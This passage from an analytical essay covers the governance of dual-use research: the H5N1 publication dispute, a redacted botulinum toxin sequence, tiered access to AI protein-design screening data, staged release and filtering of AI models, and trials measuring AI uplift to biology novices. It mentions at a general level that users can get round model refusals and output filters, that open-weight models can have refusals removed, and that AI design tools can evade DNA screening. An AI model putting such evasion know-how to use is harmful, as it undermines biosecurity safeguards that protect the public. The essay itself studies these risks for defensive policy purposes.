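More broadly, Osterholm charged that officials had designed the March agenda to produce the outcome that occurred. He did not allege a sinister motive, but he thought the government wanted a way out of an awkward situation. The experts who told the board how hard the work would be to repeat did similar research themselves, so the board's decision would affect them. Patterson denied any bias. She wrote that Osterholm had received the draft agenda eight days before the meeting and had not commented, that he had suggested no other experts, and that the board's own members were impartial specialists. These replies answer the charge of bad faith better than the complaint about the evidence, because if the speakers leaned one way, the board heard one-sided evidence regardless of who should have invited others.

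The board also depended on the agency whose research it was judging. NIH had funded both projects, managed the board and supported some of its members' own work. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, admitted that the risk of offending his funder had crossed his mind, though he said he followed his conscience when he voted to publish both papers. Fauci called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". The members had two hours to read the revised manuscripts, and Relman said he did not have enough time to assess new data that no outside scientist had reviewed.

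Secrecy made things worse. Ehrlich writes that outsiders spread mistaken accounts of the review, which board members could not correct without breaking confidentiality. She concluded that an independent commission should replace the board.

In the wider debate, experts disagreed about whether ferrets were a good model for people, whether doctors had missed many mild human cases of H5N1, and whether a flu strain that reappeared in 1977 had escaped from a laboratory. These questions have almost nothing to do with one another, yet Sandman seldom found an expert whose answers were split between the two sides of the dispute over publication. If the answers were independent and each was equally likely to favour either side, only one expert in four would give three answers favouring the same side. Some alignment is reasonable, since people who think a virus is dangerous should be more cautious about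 publishing, but that can't explain why experts' views on ferrets would predict their views on what happened in 1977.

### What hindsight can show

On 20 April, Collins and the health secretary accepted the board's advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 21 June. On the first day of the March meeting, the US government had issued a policy that, as Epstein points out, would have caught both projects at the proposal stage.

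The promised benefits are hard to find. Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017), in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?*, argued that the expected help with surveillance and preparedness had not yet appeared. *Influenza Gain-of-Function Experiments* argues instead that transmission studies help officials select viruses for pandemic vaccines. It counts 26 candidate vaccine viruses made against H5N1, but links that number to how quickly the features that immune systems recognise change in the virus. The count therefore doesn't show how much the transmission studies contributed.

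*The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments* defends the work by arguing that it proved H5N1 could become transmissible in mammals. That finding was important, but it is a benefit of doing the research, not of publishing the details. In November, the board had already recommended publishing that conclusion. To justify the March decision, its supporters would need to show that someone used the details to do something the conclusion alone did not allow, and that private sharing, had it existed, would not have worked as well.

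The absence of any known attack doesn't settle the argument either. Suppose that optimists put the chance of someone misusing the papers at 0.01% a year and pessimists put it at 1%. Over 14 years, the optimists would put the chance of no misuse at 99.9%, and the pessimists at 87%. Someone who started out thinking the two views equally likely should now be only about 53% confident in the optimists. Yet the difference between the two estimates matters a great deal when the possible harm is a pandemic. In any case, the minority had claimed that the paper would make misuse possible, not that an attack was likely.

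### Deciding after the work is done

A company that has trained a model and set a launch date is in much the same position as the board was. It has already spent the money, the people who know the product best want to release it, and the reviewers disagree about what it can do.

The board would have left a much more useful record if each member had written down the expected harm and benefit of every option before hearing which options were practical. Outsiders could then tell whether the new facts or the lack of a system of access had changed the board's decision. A company's reviewers can do the same, so that nobody later mistakes a decision to release a model because the safeguards they wanted aren't ready for a finding that the model is safe.

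Reviewers who disagree about a fact should try to agree on what evidence would settle it. For Fouchier's virus, that evidence could have been a direct comparison with ordinary H5N1, using enough animals and the same route of infection. The board had good reason not to ask for more experiments with such a virus. A company can run another trial of an AI model far more safely, provided it chooses harmless tasks, so it has less excuse for voting on a question it could test.

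Claims of benefit need the same scrutiny as claims of harm, and the people who would have to deliver the benefit should take part in it. The board questioned Fouchier for two hours but heard from few of the officials who would have had to use his data in the field. If a developer argues that a model will speed up vaccine research, its reviewers could ask vaccine laboratories what is slowing them down.

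Although nobody carried out the November advice, it delayed publication long enough to correct the widespread belief that the virus killed every ferret it reached. If the virus had instead turned out to be deadlier than people thought, the journals could still have withheld the details, but not once they had published them.

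## Redaction, delay and restricted access

In November 2011 the NSABB wanted journals to publish the bird flu findings while approved scientists got the details privately, but officials never found a way to arrange it. US policy had left little room for such a compromise. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* says that under a 1985 presidential directive, the government could only leave fundamental research open or classify it. Authors and journals can still choose to leave out details, delay publication or restrict who sees the work, and AI companies have similar options with their models.

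### What each option needs

Leaving out details works only if the missing part is hard to reconstruct from earlier papers and the authors can separate what helps attackers from what helps defenders. A health official who hears that a new toxin exists can watch for cases, but a laboratory that wants to test patients for it may need the data the authors removed.

Anyone delaying publication has to decide what event will end the delay. In 2012 the NSABB suggested that authors might wait until countermeasures had proved effective and become widely available. This condition is hard to meet, since a drug that works in mice may be years from reaching a hospital, and the people developing it may have to work without the withheld information.

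Restricted access needs someone to keep the material safe and someone to vet requests for it. The risk of a leak rises with the number of approved users. If each has a 0.1% chance of leaking the material in a year, through carelessness or on purpose, the chance of at least one leak that year is 2% with 20 users and 39% with 500. A shorter list is safer but excludes more people who could put the material to good use.

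None of these options lasts for ever. David Relman, the NSABB member who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, thought withheld data would inevitably spread, so withholding it could only give people time to reduce the risk. He also warned that researchers would damage science by withholding data casually, arbitrarily or often.

### The botulinum toxin of 2013

Relman was writing about a reportedly new form of botulinum toxin, the bacterial nerve poison in the milk-supply paper. The US government stockpiles antitoxin against it. Scientists knew of seven types, the last discovered in 1970. In October 2013 a team led by Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health reported an eighth, from a baby with botulism. In the team's mouse tests, none of the antitoxins for the seven known types neutralised it.

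Arnon proposed that the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* publish the discovery without the toxin's genetic sequence, which the journal normally required. The editors agreed and planned to release the sequence once somebody had developed an antitoxin, CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* reported at the time.

If no treatment worked, there was a good case for waiting. Even a reviewer who opposed the redaction thought that the risk of misuse outweighed the benefit of releasing the sequence immediately. But the reviewer saw little value for medicine or biodefence in a paper without the sequence, and wanted the authors to withhold the whole paper for a year or two and then publish it in full. Arnon's approach got the warning out sooner, but other scientists could not check the paper.

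They might still have checked it if Arnon had shared the material privately. NPR's *Who's protecting whom from deadly toxin* (2014) reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the bacterium in 2011, to see whether the stockpiled antitoxin would work. Officials from several agencies met Arnon in May 2012 and made the same request. The CDC received the bacterium in January 2014.

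Arnon also refused to give the sequence to university laboratories. Andreas Rummel, a toxin researcher in Germany, said that when he asked for it, Arnon told him to search the internet for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel said that without at least part of the sequence, laboratory tests could not identify patients poisoned by this toxin. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years, wrote to the journal that nobody could properly evaluate the claim of a new type without access to the material. The editors replied that they had expected Arnon to share it with reputable scientists.

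Once the CDC had the bacterium, its scientists found that the existing antitoxin protected mice. The toxin was a natural hybrid of two known types, and the part the immune system recognises closely resembled one of them, according to NPR's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014). Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who knew of the CDC's early results, published the sequence in December 2014. In CIDRAP's *Novel botulinum toxin less dangerous than thought*, the CDC's Susan Maslanka guessed that the California team got a different result because it used an older and perhaps weaker military antitoxin.

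The original alarm had some basis, however. Fan, Barash and colleagues (2019), a team that included Arnon, noted in *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* that neutralising this toxin took about 500 times as much of the stockpiled antitoxin as neutralising a standard type. They warned that a single vial might not be enough for some patients.

The secrecy was supposed to end when an antitoxin existed. One had been in the stockpile all along, but the people who could have shown that it worked did not have the bacterium. Arnon therefore controlled the test that would have ended his own restriction. An invented example shows how this can make secrecy riskier than publication:

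| Approach | Time until a treatment is proven | Chance of an attack per year until then | Total chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the sequence | 1 year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Withhold it from everyone | 3 years | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Share it with approved laboratories | 1 year | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Withholding the sequence halves the yearly risk here but exposes people to it for three times as long. Secrecy would be better if outside laboratories had little to contribute. The choice also depends on how bad an attack could be. Lewis and colleagues judge that the worst case for this toxin was a new weapon of terror, well short of a global catastrophe, and that this may make at least limited disclosure the better option.

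Paul Keim, the NSABB's former chair, reviewed the case in 2015. He praised the journal for publishing the warning without the sequence, but thought other laboratories could have received the bacterium sooner and the sequence in confidence. He proposed that a third party with no competing interest hold such data, or that a sunset clause require its eventual release.

A state health department was a poor place to keep the sequence secret. Arnon worried that anyone could request it under California's public records law. He also feared hackers, so his team deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and kept the sequence off its hard drives.

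Outsiders could not tell who had decided on the redaction. The department told the media that federal agencies had asked for it, then admitted in April 2014 that this was untrue. Federal officials had supported publication and had not recommended withholding the sequence.

### Microsoft and an outside custodian

A later project came much closer to what Keim had proposed. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous sequences. In computer studies that began in 2023, Microsoft researchers found that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins, such as the poison ricin, that the software missed. Publishing the method at once would have shown people how to get past the screening.

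Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the team copied a practice from computer security, where researchers keep a newly found flaw confidential until users have a patch. The team worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others, and delayed publication until the companies had widely adopted improved software. The article appeared in *Science* in October 2025. Its main result, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, is that updated software can flag dangerous proteins even after someone has altered their sequences with design tools.

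The delay worked better than the one in California partly because the people who could fix the problem had the details from the start. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* page lists staff of the DNA manufacturers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies among the contributors.

The patches did not settle what to publish. Some of the officials and experts whom Microsoft consulted wanted full transparency so that others could repeat the work and build on it, while others wanted restraint. The compromise was to publish the article and give the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, which shares it as follows:

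- **Tiers.** IBBIS holds the data and code in several tiers according to how hazardous they are. The lowest contains low-risk summaries, higher ones contain sensitive technical data, and the top contains critical software.
- **Vetting.** Applicants give their identity, their affiliation and what they want to do with the material. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether they are legitimate scientists doing relevant work.
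- **Agreements.** Approved users sign terms of use that include a duty not to disclose the material.
- **Later release.** IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is to take over.

Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme in perpetuity. A research grant would usually end after a few years, but the material may stay dangerous for much longer.

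Tiered access reduces the conflict between safety and letting others check the work. A scientist who doubts one of the article's figures may need only the data behind it, which the committee can share without the software. The committee can also be stricter about the top tier than about the others, whereas Arnon gave every outside laboratory the same answer.

The rule for later release is weaker than a sunset clause because somebody has to judge that the risk has subsided. A cautious custodian could postpone that judgement indefinitely, since people would blame it for an attack but hardly notice the research that secrecy prevented. A fixed date, however, may arrive before the defences are ready. Instead, the custodian could be required to justify continued secrecy every two years, say, and release anything it could no longer justify withholding.

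IBBIS also falls slightly short of the disinterested party that Keim had in mind. One of its staff, Tessa Alexanian, is an author of the *Science* article, and Microsoft pays for the programme. A critic of the article therefore has to apply to an organisation that helped to produce it. Arnon's conflict of interest was still much greater, because his rivals had to ask him for what they needed to prove him wrong.

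Microsoft believes that no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access before. But journals can impose tiers only on work submitted to them, and the researcher Anthony Gitter said at a National Academies workshop that some developers of biological AI tools simply post their models and results on their own websites.

### The counterparts in AI

AI developers have at least one counterpart for each option, and each can fail in its own way.

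| Option for a paper | Counterpart for a model | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out details | Filter dangerous material out of the training data | Users supply the missing material themselves, or the model works it out |
| Leave out details | Train the model to refuse, and filter its answers | Users find requests that get through |
| Delay publication | Release the model in stages | The next stage begins before defenders are ready |
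| Restrict access | Offer some capabilities only to checked users | An approved user misuses the access or passes it on |

Filtering the training data is the closest equivalent of redaction, and its value also depends on how hard the missing part is to reconstruct. Removing a chapter of a common textbook achieves little if a user can paste it into the conversation, but removing new data that only a few laboratories hold could achieve much more. Filtering also helps if someone steals the model's weights, because the model has no hidden knowledge to unlock, although a thief who has the missing data can train the model on it.

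Restricting data hinders legitimate scientists, and could do the most harm in an emergency. Bloomfield and colleagues have proposed assigning biological data to different levels of access. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response* (2026) points out that such a system might have restricted much of the early research on the virus, including work on how mutations affected its ability to evade antibodies. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, the form for using restricted search terms and sequences on a biological AI platform, says that approval may take up to 30 days. If cases in an outbreak doubled every five days, they would rise 64-fold in that time. Custodians could avoid most of this delay by approving public health laboratories in advance.

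Refusals and output filters leave the knowledge in the model and block it when someone asks. They are easier to get round than a real omission, but more flexible. A journal has to print the same paper for every reader, while a developer can apply a filter to the public and lift it for a toxicologist. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company uses automatic filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, exempts some trusted users from them, and pays outsiders who find ways through. Its vetting of trusted users has to be as good as its filters, since an attacker will try whichever is weaker.

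Standards for vetting are still at an early stage. Carter and Butchello (2026) wrote *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation. Jaime Yassif of NTI wrote soon afterwards that the framework recommended tiers of access, and that NTI would next define the tiers of risk and help to build a platform to demonstrate the idea. Until developers agree on such tiers, a scientist approved by one company may have to be vetted again by the next.

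Staged release combines delay with restricted access. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI planned a broad release but would at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). As with the wait for an antitoxin, the question is what has to happen before the limit ends. If it ends only because some months have passed, the delay helps only those defenders who happened to use the time.

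Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and users can remove its refusals, so its developer can rely only on filtering the training data and delaying the release. Delay achieves less if a comparable open-weight model is already available. Managed access, which Yassif describes as a way to keep people from easily removing a model's security features, is hard to combine with letting them download the model.

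### Redactions in a company's risk report

A company also has to decide what to publish about a model's dangerous capabilities, because test results that help safety researchers can also help attackers. Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its reasons for accepting them. It may redact material to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason, though it warns that the reason will often be very general.

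Unlike readers of the botulinum papers, readers of such a report know where the gaps are and who made them, but they cannot judge whether the missing information would change the conclusion. A supplier's name probably would not, but a success rate for novices easily could. Readers also cannot check whether a redaction made for public safety also spares the company embarrassment.

Anthropic handles redaction through outside review. The reviewers receive the report with only the redactions needed to comply with the law or protect legal rights. They then publish their view of whether the other redactions are reasonable, and whether any of the hidden material bears on a disagreement they have with the company. The public can therefore learn that a redaction is important without learning what it hides. This resembles the IBBIS arrangement, except that the vetted readers report their conclusions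 publicly.

The policy requires such a review only if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so significant that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. A report on a model below that threshold would not require a review even if it left out the crucial evidence on biological weapons. The company's leaders, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, decide whether the redactions are significant.

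As further checks, the trust can ask for a review at any time, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted report and can object. Anthropic says it hopes to make outside review normal practice and regards the present rules as an experiment. For biological uplift, the obvious improvement would be to make the review depend on what the company has hidden, regardless of which threshold the model has crossed.

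### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In 2013 Relman and the journal's deputy editor could not think of an earlier case of life scientists withholding results for security reasons, but they knew of similar cases in 1980s cryptography. The most striking example involving AI has since come from cryptography too.

In July 2026 Anthropic published new cryptographic attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one that seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so the company could publish them without putting anyone's data at risk.

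On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They added that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods based on different mathematics.

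This redaction suits its purpose better than the one the NSABB proposed for bird flu. Health officials needed to know which mutations to look for, but the owner of a computer system can adopt the post-quantum standards without knowing which older method is weak. The omission still makes planning harder for organisations that cannot replace everything at once, such as a bank with thousands of systems, because they cannot tell which systems are most vulnerable and should be replaced first.

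The missing details may not be hard to reconstruct. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third with a similar model could probably do the same, and it now knows that the search is worthwhile. The companies seem to accept this, as they point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research, and they have moved up the replacement of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. The secrecy probably gives people months to prepare, which helps only if they use the time.

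Withholding the methods would also be pointless if customers could ask a model to find them again. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models don't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This could shut out legitimate cryptographers, whose work is largely trying to break cryptographic systems. The companies themselves say that people come to trust these systems after repeated attempts to break them have failed.

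The public has to rely on the companies and on governments that know the details. How much an outsider could check depends on the kind of attack. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a full attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code, at least against a weaker version of the scheme, and see whether it recovers the secret keys. An attack that only speeds up breaking a cipher is harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to check that the theorem means what its authors intend.

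If the new weaknesses allow full attacks, the companies could demonstrate those attacks without revealing the methods. An outside cryptographer would create a secret key, and a company would recover it. The demonstration would disclose which algorithm was weak, so for now it would have to be confidential, with the cryptographer reporting only whether it had succeeded.

The companies have set no date for publishing the methods. The natural time would be after most of the internet has moved to the new standards, but even that may be too early. If the weaknesses affect encryption, anyone who has recorded old encrypted messages could use the published methods to read them, even after the senders have switched to the new standards.

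## Measuring uplift in experiments

To measure what a model adds, researchers run an uplift trial, in which they assign volunteers at random to work with or without the model, give everyone the same task and compare the two groups' results. If the groups are large enough, random assignment makes them roughly equal in talent and experience, so a big difference in results is probably due to the model. Having one person do the task without the model and then with it wouldn't show what the model adds, because most people do better the second time anyway.

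### How an uplift trial works

Suppose the police in the town with the lock-picking handbook want to know how much an AI model would help a burglar. They recruit 100 residents, give all of them internet access, and give half of them the model as well. The result will depend partly on whom they recruit. Locksmiths would need little help with an ordinary lock, and people who have never held a pick might not be able to use good advice, so the police could not use either group to estimate how much the model would help the other.

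The police also have to decide what the group without the model may use. Search engines now show AI-written answers above their results. Unless the police block those answers, both groups will be using AI and the difference between them will shrink.

The task, such as opening a practice lock, has to be safe but enough like burglary to be informative. The police could count the residents who open the lock within an hour. That is close to what matters, but if hardly anyone manages it, the police will learn little from the count. They could instead record how far each resident gets. This would let them detect smaller differences, but they may count progress that would be useless to a burglar.

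The person inspecting the locks should not know which residents had access to the model, because an inspector who expects AI to help may judge those residents' work more generously. Researchers call this blinding. They can't blind the participants, who know whether they are talking to a chatbot and may try harder or give up sooner because of it.

### The first trials

The early trials tested planning on paper. RAND, an American research organisation, had 15 small teams plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a model from the summer of 2023. Experts rated how viable the plans were. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, report that the ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.64). If the model made no difference, a gap at least as large as RAND's would appear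 in about 64% of such trials.

In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Both groups scored slightly higher with the model, but the differences were again small enough to be due to chance. Peppin and colleagues based their sceptical review on experiments like these. The results made a very large effect seem unlikely for the models of the time, but none of the participants did any laboratory work.

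### Active Site's laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit in Massachusetts, tested novices in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which is still the largest and longest of its kind. Its result surprised most of the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues.

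The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology content, and got new models as the companies released them. The internet group could use search engines, textbooks, YouTube and forums, but could not post questions. Active Site blocked their access to AI tools, including the summaries in search results. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before random assignment, so the training did not favour either group.

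The tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but Active Site used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody could make anything dangerous. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that does not cause disease. Participants also had a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

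Two couriers who had no part in the assessment collected the samples, and the assessors received them in mixed batches under code names. The researchers had also registered their main measure in advance, which was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for the separate tasks:

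| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The largest gap was in growing cells, and even that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The gap became significant when Hong and colleagues left out the 25 people who had dropped out or missed too many sessions. Among the rest, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without. This comparison is less reliable than the full one because the people left out may have differed between the two groups.

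The AI group also got further through the work. The researchers split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group finished the step. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people advance. In the cell task, people with AI succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. An attacker could continue after the eighth week, so faster progress might eventually lead to a higher success rate, or it might only bring people sooner to a step they cannot do.

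Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, the participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Why a doubling is still possible

This result does not prove that AI is useless to novices. Only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

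If AI made no difference, each of those nine people was about equally likely to come from either group, and the chance that exactly four came from the AI group was about 24%. If AI doubled the chance of success, about two thirds of the successful people should have come from the AI group, and the chance of exactly four was about 10%. The result is therefore only about two and a half times as likely with no effect as with a doubling. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should still give a doubling a 29% chance.

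Hong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by calculating the trial's power, or its chance of detecting a real effect. They had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 150 people would have been enough to tell those apart. At the much lower success rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A repeat would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

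After the trial, the researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which makes better use of the data than counting nine people. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with a modest hindrance, no effect or a doubling, but a fivefold gain is very unlikely.

The median forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected were 12% without AI and 27% with it. Both were too high, but the trial did not rule out the 2.25-fold increase they implied.

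### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Few people in either group assembled the DNA, and the first analysis suggested that they lacked practical skill. Of the 60 people with AI who asked for materials, 56 had apparently asked for the right ones, yet only 12 finished the task. In November 2026, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, published a reanalysis based on the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans explain in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that many of the 56 had requested both correct and incorrect pieces of DNA, then used the incorrect ones.

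| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Asked for materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 41% of them carried it out. The original figures had implied a 21% success rate for the hands-on work.

A person can choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer, so a model should be good at helping with it, but mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They think trials with newer models could find more uplift.

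A rough calculation shows how much difference better advice might have made. If all 60 people had used the right DNA and method, and 41% of them had succeeded, the same rate as those with a workable plan, 25 would have finished. That is 32% of the AI group instead of 16%. The true figure would probably be lower, because the people who spotted the right pieces were presumably more able than the others. No novice has yet tested the newer models' advice in a laboratory. Bad advice also can't explain all the failures, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

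The reanalysis is relevant to an older dispute over how much the need for tacit knowledge protects against misuse. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that a lack of skill often holds untrained people back more than a lack of knowledge. In a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, they asked ten staff who had never worked in a biology laboratory to make bacteria produce a harmless protein.

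On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without it. With groups this small, chance would produce a first-round gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the model's effect.

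The researchers learned more from watching people work. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound often gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. A novice could waste an afternoon on this advice, which an experienced technician would have ignored.

Hong and colleagues also suggest that novices may learn tacit skills, such as sterile technique or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, more easily from a demonstration than from text. This would explain the popularity of YouTube. It would also mean that a model that gave perfect written answers could still leave many novices unable to do the work.

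In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio argue that the tacit knowledge barrier is much weaker than people assume. They object that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. By their estimate, a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. To show that many people can acquire these, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a yearly competition in engineering living things.

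Degrees are weak evidence about a lone attacker, because students have teachers who notice their mistakes. Active Site's trial is better evidence, and its results partly support each side. Of the novices who had neither AI nor a teacher, 55% grew human cells, which Hong and colleagues think challenges the idea that such work requires a mentor. But more than nine in ten participants failed to complete the core tasks, despite having up to 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory.

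The two sides disagree mainly about which skills an attack would require, and no trial with harmless tasks can settle that. But a trial could show whether novices fail because they get bad advice or because they lack practical skill. Researchers could give a third group an expert's correct written plan for the same harmless task. If most of that group still failed, better advice from a model would not help novices much. If most succeeded, the low success rates of 2025 would be little reason to expect novices to fail with a model that gives correct advice.

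### Why computer tests show larger gains

Novices gain much more from AI when they do all the work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had expert scores for four sets of problems, and novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

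The 4.16 ratio makes the novices sound more capable than they were. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique on a personal blog, notes that accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so novices with AI still got roughly five in six answers wrong. (The rounded rates give a ratio of 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably includes a statistical adjustment.) The comparison with experts was also uneven because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice work, alternating between working with and without a model, while the other 47 mostly did a single programming task each.

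The models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them, so the novices must have asked poor questions or rejected good answers. They could have done better on a written test by copying the model's answers, but copying would not be enough in a laboratory, where somebody still has to carry out the instructions.

This is partly why test scores have been a poor guide to laboratory results. Anthropic reports that within a year its Claude models went from below expert level to well above it on a written test of virology troubleshooting. Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.574 on that test and the experts 0.221, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the system card Anthropic published with the model. But as Hong and colleagues point out, experts write the questions in such tests and use the correct technical terms. A novice has to notice that something is wrong, describe it in ordinary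 words and then judge whether the reply makes sense.

Newer tests include more of this work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 real decisions from laboratory records and asked AI agents to choose the next step without telling them which evidence mattered. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it. An experienced biologist might well supply such a hint without thinking about it, while a novice probably could not.

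OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks with raw laboratory data. OpenAI thinks that older tests, which use charts and images from scientific papers, may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. AI also seems to help trained scientists less in the laboratory than at their desks. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found this gap even though researchers used AI a great deal.

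### Trials that grade plans

Companies can test attack plans much faster than laboratory work. In 2025 Anthropic compared groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The indicator lists no such trial for six other developers and evidently does not count OpenAI's from 2024. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift in Anthropic's trial as notable and say that it contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards. With groups this small, one or two unusually able recruits could noticeably change an average.

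In 2026 Anthropic ran two planning trials of Claude Mythos Preview with doctoral-level biologists who had no expertise in weapons. In the first, they wrote a virology protocol. *Section 2* reports an average of 4.3 critical failures per participant with Mythos Preview, against 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and no complete protocols. But the average with the even older Opus 4.5 was 5.6. Unless Opus 4.6 was less helpful than the model it replaced, a difference of about one failure may reflect only chance or the choice of participants. The figures also compare the models only with each other, so they do not show how much any of them helped compared with using the internet alone.

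In the second trial, the biologists planned a catastrophic attack. *CB Threat Models*, another summary of the same material, reports that the graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted by the model and credible to carry out. This does not rule out a credible plan by a biologist who needed little help, or a plan that the model improved greatly but that would still have failed.

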